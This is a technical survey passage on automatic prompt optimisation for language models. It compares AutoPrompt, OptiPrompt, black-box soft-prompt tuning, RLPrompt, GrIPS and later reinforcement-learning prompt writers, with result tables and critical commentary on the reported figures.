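AutoPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts, which can be guessed from the training data, but by only 2.4 on hard ones. OptiPrompt kept a lead of 8.7 points on the hard facts. The distinction between easy and hard facts matters most for measuring what a model knows, since a prompt that has picked up useful patterns from the training data still gives better answers.

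### Fifteen models compared

BERT is a favourable case for AutoPrompt. In *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on 15 models, searching for prompts on each model separately. The majority baseline, computed separately for each relation, is 26.9%.

| Model | Hand-written | Mined | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
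|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 34.8 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa large | 31.6 | 40.5 | 44.1 | 47.4 |
| BART large | 27.1 | 36.8 | 26.6 | 45.1 |
| T5 large | 28.2 | 36.1 | 42.0 | 44.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 13.7 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 38.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 15.5 | 20.0 | 12.9 | 44.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0 | 21.3 | 15.4 | 47.8 |
| Average of all 15 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 32.6 | 43.4 |

Hand-written prompts average below the majority baseline, and AutoPrompt averages less than six points above it. On GPT-2 large and XL, and on BART large, AutoPrompt did worse than both the mined and the hand-written prompts. On GPT-2, the comparison if anything put the mined and hand-written prompts at a disadvantage, because Rakotonirina and colleagues had to cut off any words that came after the blank. Mined prompts are also made of tokens, so AutoPrompt's search missed better discrete prompts on these three models.

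All four sizes of GPT-2 scored below the majority baseline with AutoPrompt and well above it with OptiPrompt. GPT-2 is the only left-to-right family in the comparison, so it is the closest to current models. However, OptiPrompt's scores include whatever it learned from the training facts, and AutoPrompt beat it on BERT base and the smallest T5.

### Tuning vectors without gradients

Prompt tuning needs gradients, which companies that sell access to a model don't normally provide. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, found a way to do without them. Their soft prompt for RoBERTa large had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers. That makes 51,200 numbers, far too many for a search that only sees scores. They searched over 500 numbers instead, $z$, and expanded these into a full prompt:

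$$p = Az + p_0$$

$A$ is a fixed table of random numbers, and $p_0$ is a starting prompt, usually the embeddings of 50 random tokens. The evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES draws 20 versions of $z$ from a normal distribution and uses the model to compute the loss for each. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better versions and draws again. The default limit is 8,000 calls to the model, or 400 rounds. Each call covers all the training examples, so with 32 examples the model processes 256,000 inputs.

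With 16 examples per class, the method classified 89.6% of film reviews correctly, compared with 79.8% for a hand-written prompt, 85.4% for fine-tuning and 68.2% for prompt tuning with gradients. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent overfits when there are so few examples.

The reported average over seven tasks is 83.9 for black-box tuning and 78.9 for fine-tuning, but this comparison is not quite fair. For the three sentence-pair tasks, black-box tuning started from a prompt already trained on MNLI, a large labelled set of such pairs, and fine-tuning had no such help. From a random start, black-box tuning averaged 73.0, below fine-tuning.

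The method works only if the service accepts vectors. *CBP-Tuning* (2025), a later method, still has to insert its changes after the embedding layer, but the paper describes two alternatives that avoid this requirement. InstructZero tunes vectors for an open model, which then writes an ordinary instruction for the closed one. Proxy-tuning trains a small model and applies the change in that model's predictions to the large model's predictions, which requires access to the large model's output scores. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) estimates most of the large model's outputs instead of requesting them, and uses 1.38% of the calls that an earlier method needed.

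### Why the vectors can't be rounded to words

Tuning vectors is quick, but replacing each one with the nearest token to get a prompt that works in any text box can lose the improvement. In the toy example, the best vector is (1, −0.5). By dot product, the usual measure of nearness, the nearest token is "Clone" with 2.5, compared with 1.0 for "totally". But "Clone" was no better than the mask token the search started from.

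Rounding also works badly in real models. Rakotonirina and colleagues took OptiPrompt vectors for BERT that had started from random numbers and rounded them to the nearest tokens, and accuracy fell from 48.3% to 1.2%. Vectors that started from real words rounded back to the same words.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, went further and showed that a good soft prompt can round to almost any text one likes. They chose 62 texts that had nothing to do with the task: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection of text. They then tuned vectors for GPT-2 large with a penalty for straying from the embeddings of the chosen text:

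$$\text{loss on the task} \;+\; 0.01 \times \frac{\lVert p - E(\text{text})\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $p$ is the soft prompt, $E(\text{text})$ is the text's embeddings, and $L$ is the text's length in tokens. The table compares the accuracy of vectors tuned with and without the penalty. The last column gives how closely the rounded prompt matched the chosen text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Match with the text |
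|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Opinion or fact | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One soft prompt that rounded exactly to an instruction about combining two facts sorted news by topic with 89.2% accuracy. Another rounded to a line of computer code and rated film reviews on five levels about as well as unrestricted vectors did. Tying the vectors to a correct description of the task had no advantage over tying them to irrelevant text, since accuracy fell by an average of 1.6% with correct descriptions and 1.5% with irrelevant texts. The penalty reduced accuracy less in larger models, by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in XL. Only very short texts, of about four tokens, were hard to match.

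This happens because each token is the nearest one for a whole region of vectors, not just for its own embedding. A model with many layers can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region, and rounding both to the same token discards that difference. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could sell a soft prompt for ranking job applicants, show customers a harmless interpretation of it, and hide that it discriminates against a minority.

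More recent work uses a model to translate the vectors into text instead of rounding each one to its nearest token. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B to take a soft prompt as input and write a text prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, has the model describe pictures while the soft prompt is active and then summarise the descriptions as an instruction. The instruction scored 12.5 on a test of finding objects in images, compared with 12.2 for the same procedure without the soft prompt, so the vectors contributed very little to the score. The study also found that replacing each vector with its nearest token kept most of the gain. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that the nearest token was usually a plain space, which the researchers had chosen as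 a starting point because it changes nothing.

### Where soft prompts are still useful

*A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists familiar weaknesses of the method: training is sensitive to its settings, small models benefit less, and the meaning of the vectors is poorly understood. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates it well for reliability and because a soft prompt can be removed completely, but poorly for ease of use because it requires a training setup. The vectors are also largely specific to the model they were trained with.

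Soft prompts remain attractive when one model has to serve many tasks, because the vectors for one task can be left out for the others. The object-finding test used 20 specialised kinds of image, such as aerial and industrial photographs, with ten labelled images for each. An 8-billion-weight model scored 10.8 when given only the names of the objects, and the best search for a written prompt raised this to 12.5. Soft prompts of one to three vectors per kind of image, averaging 7,168 numbers, raised it to 14.2. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a compact set of weight changes, needed 174.6 million numbers to match that, and the model then lost 35% of its accuracy on general questions about images.

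These are single runs, and scores varied by 20 to 28% with the random starting conditions. On one set of images, using eight vectors instead of one or two lowered the score to 5.9, below the 27.6 reached without any soft prompt. Vectors placed between the image and the text averaged 12.4 on a smaller selection of the data, compared with 9.6 in the usual place at the front. On medical images, neither soft prompts nor LoRA scored above 1, while a specialised detector trained on the same ten images reached 35.3, so the general model probably lacked the knowledge a prompt could have drawn on.

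Vectors can also carry information that isn't text. *Modeling Code* (2025) describes systems in which a second network learns to turn a graph (a set of items and the links between them) into vectors for a frozen language model. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) uses a soft prompt to keep a frozen model accurate while protecting the privacy of users' text.

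## Training a small network to write the prompt: RLPrompt

AutoPrompt and most ways of tuning soft prompts need the model's gradients. RLPrompt finds real tokens without them, using only the probabilities of the label words. It trains a small network by trial and error to write a prompt, rather than editing one. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the network acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely.

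### The procedure

RLPrompt uses two frozen language models. The task model, such as RoBERTa large, will use the finished prompt. The policy model helps to write it, and for this Deng and colleagues used distilGPT-2, a left-to-right model with 82 million weights. They inserted a small trainable network just before distilGPT-2's output. It takes the 768 numbers that distilGPT-2 uses to represent the text so far, expands them to 2,048 and shrinks them back to 768. Training changes only this network's weights, which number about 3.1 million (2 × 768 × 2,048).

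For classification, training repeats these steps:

1. Give distilGPT-2 the single word "classification". The trainable layer changes the 768 numbers that come out, and distilGPT-2's own output layer turns the result into a probability for every token.
2. Draw one of the 256 most probable tokens at random, favouring the likelier ones. Add it to the text and continue until the prompt has two or five tokens.
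3. Write 16 prompts this way. Put each into the template with every training example, run the task model, and compute a reward from the probabilities of the label words. Average the reward over the examples.
4. Adjust the trainable layer so that it favours the prompts with high rewards.

RLPrompt tests its current prompts on the validation examples every ten rounds. After training, one can build a prompt from the most probable token at each position and discard the layer. Deng and colleagues reported the average score of the three prompts with the highest validation accuracy in each run.

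RLPrompt needs no gradient from the task model because that model only supplies the reward, which is a number. Updating the layer requires knowing how its weights affect the probability of each token in the prompt. DistilGPT-2 produces those probabilities, so the backward pass goes through distilGPT-2, not the task model.

RLPrompt needs a large number of queries. Finding a five-token prompt takes 12,000 rounds, and a task with two classes has 32 training examples, so a full run puts about 6.1 million inputs through the task model, 24 times as many as black-box tuning at its default limit. A run with RoBERTa large took about four hours on one NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, but 6.1 million paid requests to a commercial service would be expensive.

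### Learning from a reward that comes only at the end

The reward arrives when the prompt is complete, so a bad reward for a five-token prompt doesn't show which token caused it. RLPrompt handles this with an algorithm that Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021) adapted from robotics in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*.

A Q-value is the reward one can expect from choosing a certain token now and continuing well. A language model's last step is to compute a score for every token and convert the scores into probabilities. Guo and colleagues treat these scores as Q-values, so a token with a higher expected reward is automatically more probable:

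$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

Here $s$ is the prompt so far, $a$ is a possible next token and $\pi$ is its probability. The method is called "soft" because the objective includes a bonus for randomness, which keeps the network trying tokens other than the one it currently gives the highest probability.

Suppose that a prompt has one token, and that the only two candidates earn rewards of 2 and 1. The best policy under this objective chooses them 73% and 27% of the time. Subtracting the logarithm of each probability from the token's reward gives the same total for both:

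$$2 - \log 0.73 = 1 - \log 0.27 = 2.31$$

This total is the value of the position, $V = \log(e^2 + e^1)$. The same balance holds at every position of a longer prompt. Leaving out a discount factor, it is

$$V(s_t) = R - \sum_{l=t}^{T} \log \pi(z_l \mid s_l)$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $z_t, \dots, z_T$ are the tokens still to come. Training reduces the difference between the two sides, so the final reward corrects every position directly. Each probability also depends on the scores of all the tokens, so one update adjusts the whole vocabulary and not just the chosen token. Guo and colleagues combine this with a version that compares neighbouring positions.

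Scaling up the rewards makes the policy less random. With rewards of 10 and 5 instead of 2 and 1, the better token would get over 99% of the probability. Deng and colleagues multiplied all their classification rewards by 5, which makes the network shift probability to good prompts sooner.

### Rewarding the gap between the answers

For classification, the reward is based on the gap between the probability of the correct label word and the highest probability of any other label word. Deng and colleagues multiply the gap by 200 if it is positive, meaning the prediction is right, and by 180 if it is negative. They tuned both values on validation data.

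If "great" gets a probability of 0.60 and "terrible" 0.25 for a positive review, the prediction is right and the reward is 200 × 0.35 = 70. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward is 180 × (−0.35) = −63.

The gap prevents a failure that can occur when the reward is only the probability of the correct label word. Compare a prompt that pushes the model towards "great" whatever the review with one that nudges it weakly towards the right answer each time:

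| | Always "great" | Weakly right |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review: "great", "terrible" | 0.95, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.30 |
| Negative review: "great", "terrible" | 0.95, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Average probability of the right word | 0.485 | 0.40 |
| Average gap reward | 9.3 | 20 |

Rewarding the probability alone would favour the useless prompt, but the gap reward favours the good one because a confident wrong answer lowers the reward almost as much as a confident right answer raises it.

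Deng and colleagues describe the general idea as a sudden increase in reward once the prompt achieves something worthwhile, but their formula has no jump. The reward is continuous at zero, where its slope changes from 180 to 200. Equal multipliers would separate the two prompts in the table slightly better, giving them rewards of 0 and 20.

RLPrompt tested the piecewise part of its reward by training five times with it and five times without it, on film reviews and on news topics, using a small version of RoBERTa. The full reward produced strong prompts more consistently and led to higher average accuracy.

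### Putting easy and hard inputs on the same scale

Some inputs get high rewards with almost any prompt. If the task is to make a negative sentence positive, for example, one sentence may need a single word changed and another a complete rewrite. RLPrompt therefore converts the rewards for each input into z-scores by subtracting the average reward over the prompts tried on that input and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards.

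| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on an easy input | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Reward on a hard input | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| z-score on either input | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The averages are 70 and 20, and both rows have a standard deviation of 10. In raw rewards, the worst prompt on the easy input appears twice as good as the best prompt on the hard one.

Deng and colleagues trained the network five times with and without z-scores on the task of rewriting reviews. Training without z-scores easily collapsed under the original settings, so they tuned that version separately, changing its reward range from [50, 100] to [−50, 50]. The version with z-scores still did better and varied less between runs.

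One drawback is that rewards of 69, 70 and 71 also become −1, 0 and 1. When prompts earn similar rewards, the z-score magnifies the small differences between them, including noise.

### Results with 16 examples per class

Deng and colleagues compared RLPrompt with other methods on RoBERTa large, using 16 training and 16 validation examples per class. They drew five sets of examples and trained three times on each. The tasks in the seven main datasets are rating reviews, with two or five classes, and sorting news by topic.

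| Method | Film reviews, two labels | Yelp reviews, five labels | News topics | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPrompt, five tokens | 92.5 | 44.8 | 80.2 | 75.8 |
| Black-box tuning, 50 vectors plus a written prompt | 89.1 | 44.8 | 83.5 | 74.7 |
| RLPrompt, two tokens | 90.3 | 45.6 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| One solved example per class in the prompt | 85.9 | 49.4 | 74.9 | 72.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 80.6 | 51.0 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
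| GrIPS | 87.1 | 47.2 | 65.4 | 69.4 |
| Soft prompt tuning | 73.8 | 49.1 | 82.6 | 69.2 |
| Hand-written prompt | 82.8 | 42.1 | 76.9 | 68.6 |
| Written instructions | 89.0 | 43.0 | 54.8 | 66.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 75.0 | 29.0 | 65.7 | 56.7 |

The paper prints an average of 58.5 for written instructions, but the seven scores in that row average 66.7.

RLPrompt has the highest average, though it leads black-box tuning by only 1.1 points. GrIPS is ahead on the five-label Yelp reviews, contrary to the paper's claim that RLPrompt beats GrIPS and AutoPrompt on every dataset.

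Deng and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, and results can depend on who runs them. For film reviews with 16 examples per class, Sun and colleagues had measured 85.4% for fine-tuning the same model, almost five points more than Deng and colleagues did. The two groups' scores for black-box tuning were close, with Sun and colleagues reporting 89.6%.

AutoPrompt's low score is a poor guide to its performance in normal use. Here it had only 32 examples for proposing and comparing tokens. With the full training set it was built for and its own choice of label words, it scored 16 points higher on film reviews.

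Fine-tuning beat RLPrompt on the five-label Yelp reviews and on news topics, and by much more on four additional datasets:

| Method | Opinion or fact (2 classes) | Question type (6) | Yahoo topics (10) | Wikipedia categories (14) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 89.0 | 83.9 | 65.6 | 97.7 | 84.1 |
| RLPrompt, five tokens | 81.2 | 57.6 | 48.6 | 84.6 | 68.0 |
| Black-box tuning, 50 vectors plus a written prompt | 71.8 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 90.2 | 64.6 |
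| Hand-written prompt | 51.5 | 31.8 | 18.1 | 59.2 | 40.2 |

Deng and colleagues attribute this to the larger training sets that come with more classes. That can't be the whole explanation, since the opinion-or-fact dataset has only two classes and so the same 32 training examples as the film reviews. Across all eleven datasets, fine-tuning averages 74.8 and RLPrompt 73.0, and fine-tuning scores higher on six. RLPrompt's advantage is mainly on sentiment, where RoBERTa already does well with a simple prompt.

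RLPrompt can partly make up for badly chosen label words. On film reviews, its accuracy was 92.8% with "terrible" and "great", 91.2% with "bad" and "good", and 92.2% with "negative" and "positive", while the hand-written prompt's accuracy varied by six points across these pairs. On news topics, however, replacing "World, Sports, Business, Tech" with "Global, Athletics, Finance, Technology" lowered RLPrompt's accuracy from 77.6% to 65.3% and the hand-written prompt's from 76.9% to 63.5%. The search hardly helped there, so trying several sets of label words is still worthwhile.

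### Rewriting sentences in another style

Deng and colleagues also used RLPrompt to make GPT-2 turn negative Yelp reviews into positive ones and vice versa. They had no correct answers to compare the outputs with, so they used the sum of two scores as the reward. One score measured how much of the original content the new sentence kept, by comparing the two sentences' token embeddings. The other was the probability that a classifier gave to the desired sentiment.

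They measured content, style and fluency automatically. Their main measure, $J$, multiplies the three scores for each sentence and then averages the products. An output that copies its input keeps all of the content but scores close to zero for style, so its product is also close to zero.

| Method | Content | Style | Fluency | $J$ | Human rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiRR, a fine-tuned GPT-2 | 78.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 59.6 | 4.72 |
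| No prompt | 37.4 | 94.8 | 97.6 | 33.6 | – |
| Hand-written prompts, average of three | 64.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 53.4 | 4.49 |
| RLPrompt with GPT-2 XL | 72.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 61.4 | 4.63 |

Five graduate students rated 100 outputs from each method for content, style and fluency, and the last column combines the three ratings. They rated the fine-tuned model highest, while RLPrompt scored highest on the automatic measure. This may be partly because RLPrompt's reward included the content measure used in the test, so the search had optimised for it. The raters' agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.35 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the differences between the ratings are small.

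The three hand-written prompts varied widely around their average, scoring 62.3, 50.5 and 47.4 on $J$. The best was slightly ahead of RLPrompt's average. It read "Here is some text", followed by the sentence and a request for a more positive or negative rewrite. Someone who had tried all three and kept the best would have gained nothing from the search, which took about a day with GPT-2 XL.

A harder test was to rewrite modern English as Shakespearean English and the reverse, using 100 examples of each style. RLPrompt scored 26.7 on $J$, compared with 22.2 for hand-written prompts and 30.3 for STRAP, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the full dataset.

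### Known weaknesses

Deng and colleagues did not try RLPrompt on models as large as GPT-3. They note that designing a reward may take knowledge of the task, and suggest learning the reward from data. The prompts are mostly gibberish, although many still worked when moved to another model. Forcing them to be fluent lowered the scores.

According to *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2024), part of the gibberish may come from the design of the trainable layer. The layer produces 768 numbers, from which the policy model has to derive a Q-value for each of about 50,000 tokens, so it can't get them all right. Training gives more weight to errors on probable tokens, so the values of improbable tokens are the least accurate. Some of these values come out far too high, and the network keeps trying those tokens.

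Choi and colleagues changed RLPrompt to ignore the roughly 80% of the vocabulary to which the policy model gave the lowest next-token probabilities. They also used a different randomness bonus, which gives many low-valued tokens a probability of exactly zero. Average accuracy on seven classification datasets rose from 81.6% to 82.8%, and the changed method tried fewer prompts and produced more natural wording. Five of the seven datasets also appear in the main RLPrompt comparison, but the average there is not comparable with these.

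*StablePrompt* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested RLPrompt on Gemma 7B, a more recent model trained to follow instructions, with 16 examples per class. RLPrompt did worse than hand-written prompts, averaging 61.3% against 65.2% over six tasks and reaching 70.8% against 89.1% on film reviews. A few odd tokens may do less for a model trained this way, though these results come from a rerun by the developers of a competing method.

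### Training a whole language model to write prompts

Later methods train a language model that can already write instructions, instead of a small layer inside distilGPT-2. *PRewrite* (2024) gives the model a hand-written prompt and a general request to improve it, then uses reinforcement learning to train it on how well its rewritten prompts work on a task model. The task model may be larger and available only through an API.

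Training a whole model this way can be unstable, because a few misleading rewards may lead it to stop writing sensible text. StablePrompt keeps a copy of the best version so far, called the anchor, and penalises the model for moving too far from it. If the model gets much worse than the anchor, training returns to the anchor. The reward combines accuracy with RLPrompt's gap, which distinguishes between prompts with the same accuracy.

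StablePrompt averaged 76.4% in the Gemma test. This figure is probably somewhat too high, since Kwon and colleagues tried five prompts on the test data and reported the best result. They describe this as RLPrompt's procedure, but Deng and colleagues chose three prompts on validation data and averaged their results.

#### Why the search works on some tasks and not others

When a model writes out its answer, the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. RLPrompt's classification reward avoids this noise because it uses the probabilities of the label words, which stay the same each time. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how the noise affects prompt search. With 30 questions, one answer to each, and an even chance of getting each right, the measured accuracy is typically off by about nine percentage points. This makes it hard to tell apart two prompts whose true accuracies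 differ by two points.

Using more questions reduces the noise, but on varied tasks it also reduces the real difference between prompts, because a prompt that helps with one mathematics problem may hurt with another, and over many problems these effects cancel out. Gao and colleagues therefore trained on only the few questions whose results depended most on the prompt.

A Qwen3 model with four billion weights was trained to write prompts for a frozen copy of itself, using the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training on all 30 barely changed accuracy on the 2025 problems, from 47.0% to 47.2%. Training on two well-chosen problems raised it to 54.0%. Another pair gave 50.1%, and two runs with a single problem gave 47.8% and 45.0%, so accuracy depended heavily on which problems were used.

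The opposite happened on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A good prompt for IFBench tends to help on most questions. Training on all 64 questions raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%, while training on one raised it to only 35.4%. It is therefore worth scoring a few different prompts several times each before a long search. If their scores differ no more than repeated runs of one prompt do, they provide little guidance for the search.

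#### Showing the writer what went wrong

RLPrompt's network learns only from a numerical reward. Some newer methods also show the prompt-writing model how the task model failed. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write prompts for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. They stored the best prompts so far with written criticism of their mistakes, and gave Flash-Lite a sample of these each time it wrote a prompt.

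On Dyck Languages, where the model must find the first mistake in reasoning about nested brackets, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 91.3%. GEPA, an instruction optimiser that revises prompts after reading failures, reached 79.2%. The stored criticism cut training from 195 steps to 102 but added only 2.6 points to final accuracy. On resolving ambiguous pronouns, the lead over GEPA was 1.5 points and not statistically significant. The test sets had fewer than 50 questions, so all these figures are rough.

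*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains a Qwen model with nine billion weights to write one prompt for a whole task. The model is given ten questions, the task model's answers and whether each answer was right. The reward is the task model's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt. Training uses GRPO, which compares each prompt with others written from the same ten examples, much as RLPrompt's z-score does. It took 12,800 prompts per benchmark, compared with 192,000 for RLPrompt.

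The task model was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The table compares the trained writer with the same model before training and with two much larger models from July 2026, which wrote prompts from the same kind of examples. The first three benchmarks cover puzzles, multi-step reasoning and planning how to stack blocks. The fourth, JustLogic, tests deduction, and no writer was trained on it.

| Prompt written by | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench | JustLogic |
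|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (baseline prompt) | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Qwen, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen, trained | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0 to 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |

On Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the small trained model wrote better prompts than either large model and beat GEPA. But it had learned from thousands of scored prompts on each benchmark, while the large models received no feedback on theirs. On JustLogic, where the small model had no such advantage, both large models did better, and GEPA reached 65.5%.

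Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b improves a lot when set to reason for longer, and then ran it at its lowest reasoning setting. One of the learned prompts forbids guessing and requires every step to be written out. Some of the gain may therefore be available by raising the reasoning setting. The trained writer was also less reliable with other task models. It raised gpt-oss-120b's score on Enigmata by 12.3 points, but on average it slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models from outside the gpt-oss family.

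#### Other variations

A prompt writer can also produce a different prompt for every input, as in *GPS* (2025). The writer might solve the problem itself and put the answer in the prompt, so a separate model checks each prompt for the answer during training. Such a method has to run the writer on every input, while RLPrompt and RLPE need to run it only once.

*Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to choose among ready-made ways of rewording a coding prompt. The reward comes from running the generated program against tests, which are needed only during training. *GFlowPO* (2026) replaces ordinary reinforcement learning with a probabilistic method, on the grounds that existing prompt-writing approaches explore too little of the enormous space of possible prompts.

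## Editing a written instruction: GrIPS

AutoPrompt and RLPrompt assemble a prompt from individual tokens, and the result rarely makes sense to a reader. GrIPS, short for Gradient-free Instructional Prompt Search, starts from an instruction that a person wrote and changes it phrase by phrase. Prasad and colleagues designed it to work on models available only through an API, so it needs no gradients and no second network to train.

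### The procedure

With the default settings, the search runs as follows:

1. Score the written instruction on the score set of 100 labelled examples. This is the current instruction.
2. Split it into phrases with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence.
3. Make five new versions of the current instruction by applying randomly chosen edits to it.
4. Score all five. If the best one beats the current instruction, it becomes the current instruction.
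5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to ten rounds, but stop early after a set number of rounds without an improvement.

*Plum* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2023) reuses the GrIPS edits with other search strategies. It uses a parser to produce a tree in which words join into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, then merges the branches from the bottom up until the instruction consists of a few phrases that don't overlap. Editing single words would mostly break the grammar, and editing whole sentences would leave very few options, since many instructions have only two or three sentences.

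GrIPS uses four edits. Suppose the instruction is "Read the review carefully and answer positive or negative based on its content" (an invented example), and the parser treats "read the review carefully", "answer positive or negative" and "based on its content" as phrases.

| Edit | What it does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes a phrase and stores it | Read the review carefully and answer positive or negative |
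| Swap | Exchanges two phrases | Answer positive or negative and read the review carefully based on its content |
| Paraphrase | Replaces a phrase with a reworded version | Read the review carefully and answer positive or negative according to what it says |
| Add | Puts a deleted phrase back in a random place | Read the review carefully based on its content and answer positive or negative |

The add edit can use only phrases that the search has already deleted. Paraphrasing needs another model, but a small one is enough. GrIPS uses PEGASUS, a model that rewords text.

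The basic search is greedy, like AutoPrompt's, and can miss an improvement that takes two edits. A beam search makes this less likely by keeping several instructions instead of one. In each round it edits all of them, scores the new versions, and keeps the best few. A version that ranks third after the first edit can then stay in the search long enough to get the second. The number of queries grows with the number of instructions kept, so a beam of three needs about three times as many as the basic search.

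### Scoring a candidate

GrIPS doesn't compare instructions by plain accuracy. Its score is

$$\text{score} = \text{balanced accuracy} + 10\,H, \qquad H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Balanced accuracy is the percentage of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions, where $p_c$ is the share of predictions that were label $c$. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer, and highest when it gives all answers equally often. The formula here assumes natural logarithms.

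Suppose a score set has 80 positive and 20 negative reviews. One prompt makes the model answer "positive" every time, and another leads it to classify 70% of each class correctly.

| | Always "positive" | Right on 70% of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50 | 70 |
| Share of "positive" predictions | 100% | 62% |
| Entropy bonus | 0 | 6.6 |
| Score | 50 | 76.6 |

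Plain accuracy would favour the prompt that ignores the review, a problem that AutoPrompt also had with unbalanced data.

The entropy term can outweigh a small difference in balanced accuracy. A candidate with a balanced accuracy of 61 whose predictions split 90/10 has an entropy of 0.325 and scores 64.3. One with a balanced accuracy of 60 and a 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.611 and scores 66.1, so it ranks higher.

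With two labels, the bonus can reach 6.9 points, when the model's predictions are split evenly between them. Improvements from the whole search were often smaller than that. The bonus also doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right, so some accepted edits may have done little more than make the model's answers more varied. Anyone running GrIPS should therefore record balanced accuracy separately from the score.

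### The number of queries

GrIPS scores up to 50 edited versions of the instruction on 100 examples each. This takes 5,000 queries per task, plus 100 for the original instruction, or fewer if the search stops early. RLPrompt needs more than a thousand times as many queries.

The price of a full run depends mainly on the length of the examples. If the instruction and one example come to 200 tokens, a run sends about a million tokens. The answers are only a word long, so the cost is roughly the provider's price for that much input. Tasks with long passages of text cost several times more. A model that reasons before answering also produces output tokens for its reasoning, which can easily cost more than the input.

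### Results on eight tasks

Prasad and colleagues tested GrIPS on eight classification tasks from Natural Instructions, a collection of tasks with instructions written for people. They used GPT-2 XL and two InstructGPT models, babbage and the larger curie, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Always predicting the most common label gives an average accuracy of 59.8%.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain | Difference from the baseline after the search |
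|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 49.5 | 58.9 | 9.36 | −0.9 |
| InstructGPT babbage | 55.8 | 60.1 | 4.29 | +0.3 |
| InstructGPT curie | 63.7 | 66.1 | 2.36 | +6.3 |

GPT-2 XL gained the most from the search, but it also started lowest, at about chance level on these two-answer tasks. It still finished slightly below the majority baseline, which babbage only just reached. Only curie was clearly above the baseline, and it was already 3.9 points ahead before the search.

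A model can use its input and still fall below the baseline. The score rewards balanced accuracy, so the search will pass over a prompt that always gives the common answer, even when that prompt has higher plain accuracy. In the example of the 100 reviews, the better prompt is ten points below the baseline. But an average accuracy of 58.9% doesn't show whether GPT-2 XL had learned to separate the two answers, which would require the accuracy on each class. Where plain accuracy is what matters, babbage with an edited instruction has almost no practical value on these tasks.

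Prasad and colleagues expected the search to help less with models that follow instructions better, and the three gains fit this. But the gains are weak evidence, because GPT-2 XL and the InstructGPT models differ in other ways too, and a model that starts with higher accuracy has fewer errors to correct. The gains were similar for OPT, BLOOM and FLAN-T5, three other families of language models.

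GrIPS also helped when the prompt combined the instruction with solved examples. Given the same data and computation budget, it did better than both rewriting the instruction by hand and using prompts made only of examples. Prasad and colleagues found it comparable to some methods that tune with gradients. In Deng and colleagues' comparison on RoBERTa, it performed about as well as fine-tuning and soft prompt tuning.

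The results of these comparisons depend on how small the training set is. Fine-tuning improves with more training examples, while GrIPS can use them only to score its candidate instructions more accurately.

### Why the score set should not be too small

Reducing the score set from 100 examples to 20 made the gain smaller. When a prompt is right about half the time, its measured accuracy is typically off by five percentage points on 100 examples and eleven on 20. Each round's edits improve accuracy by a few points at most, so with 20 examples the search picks among them largely at random.

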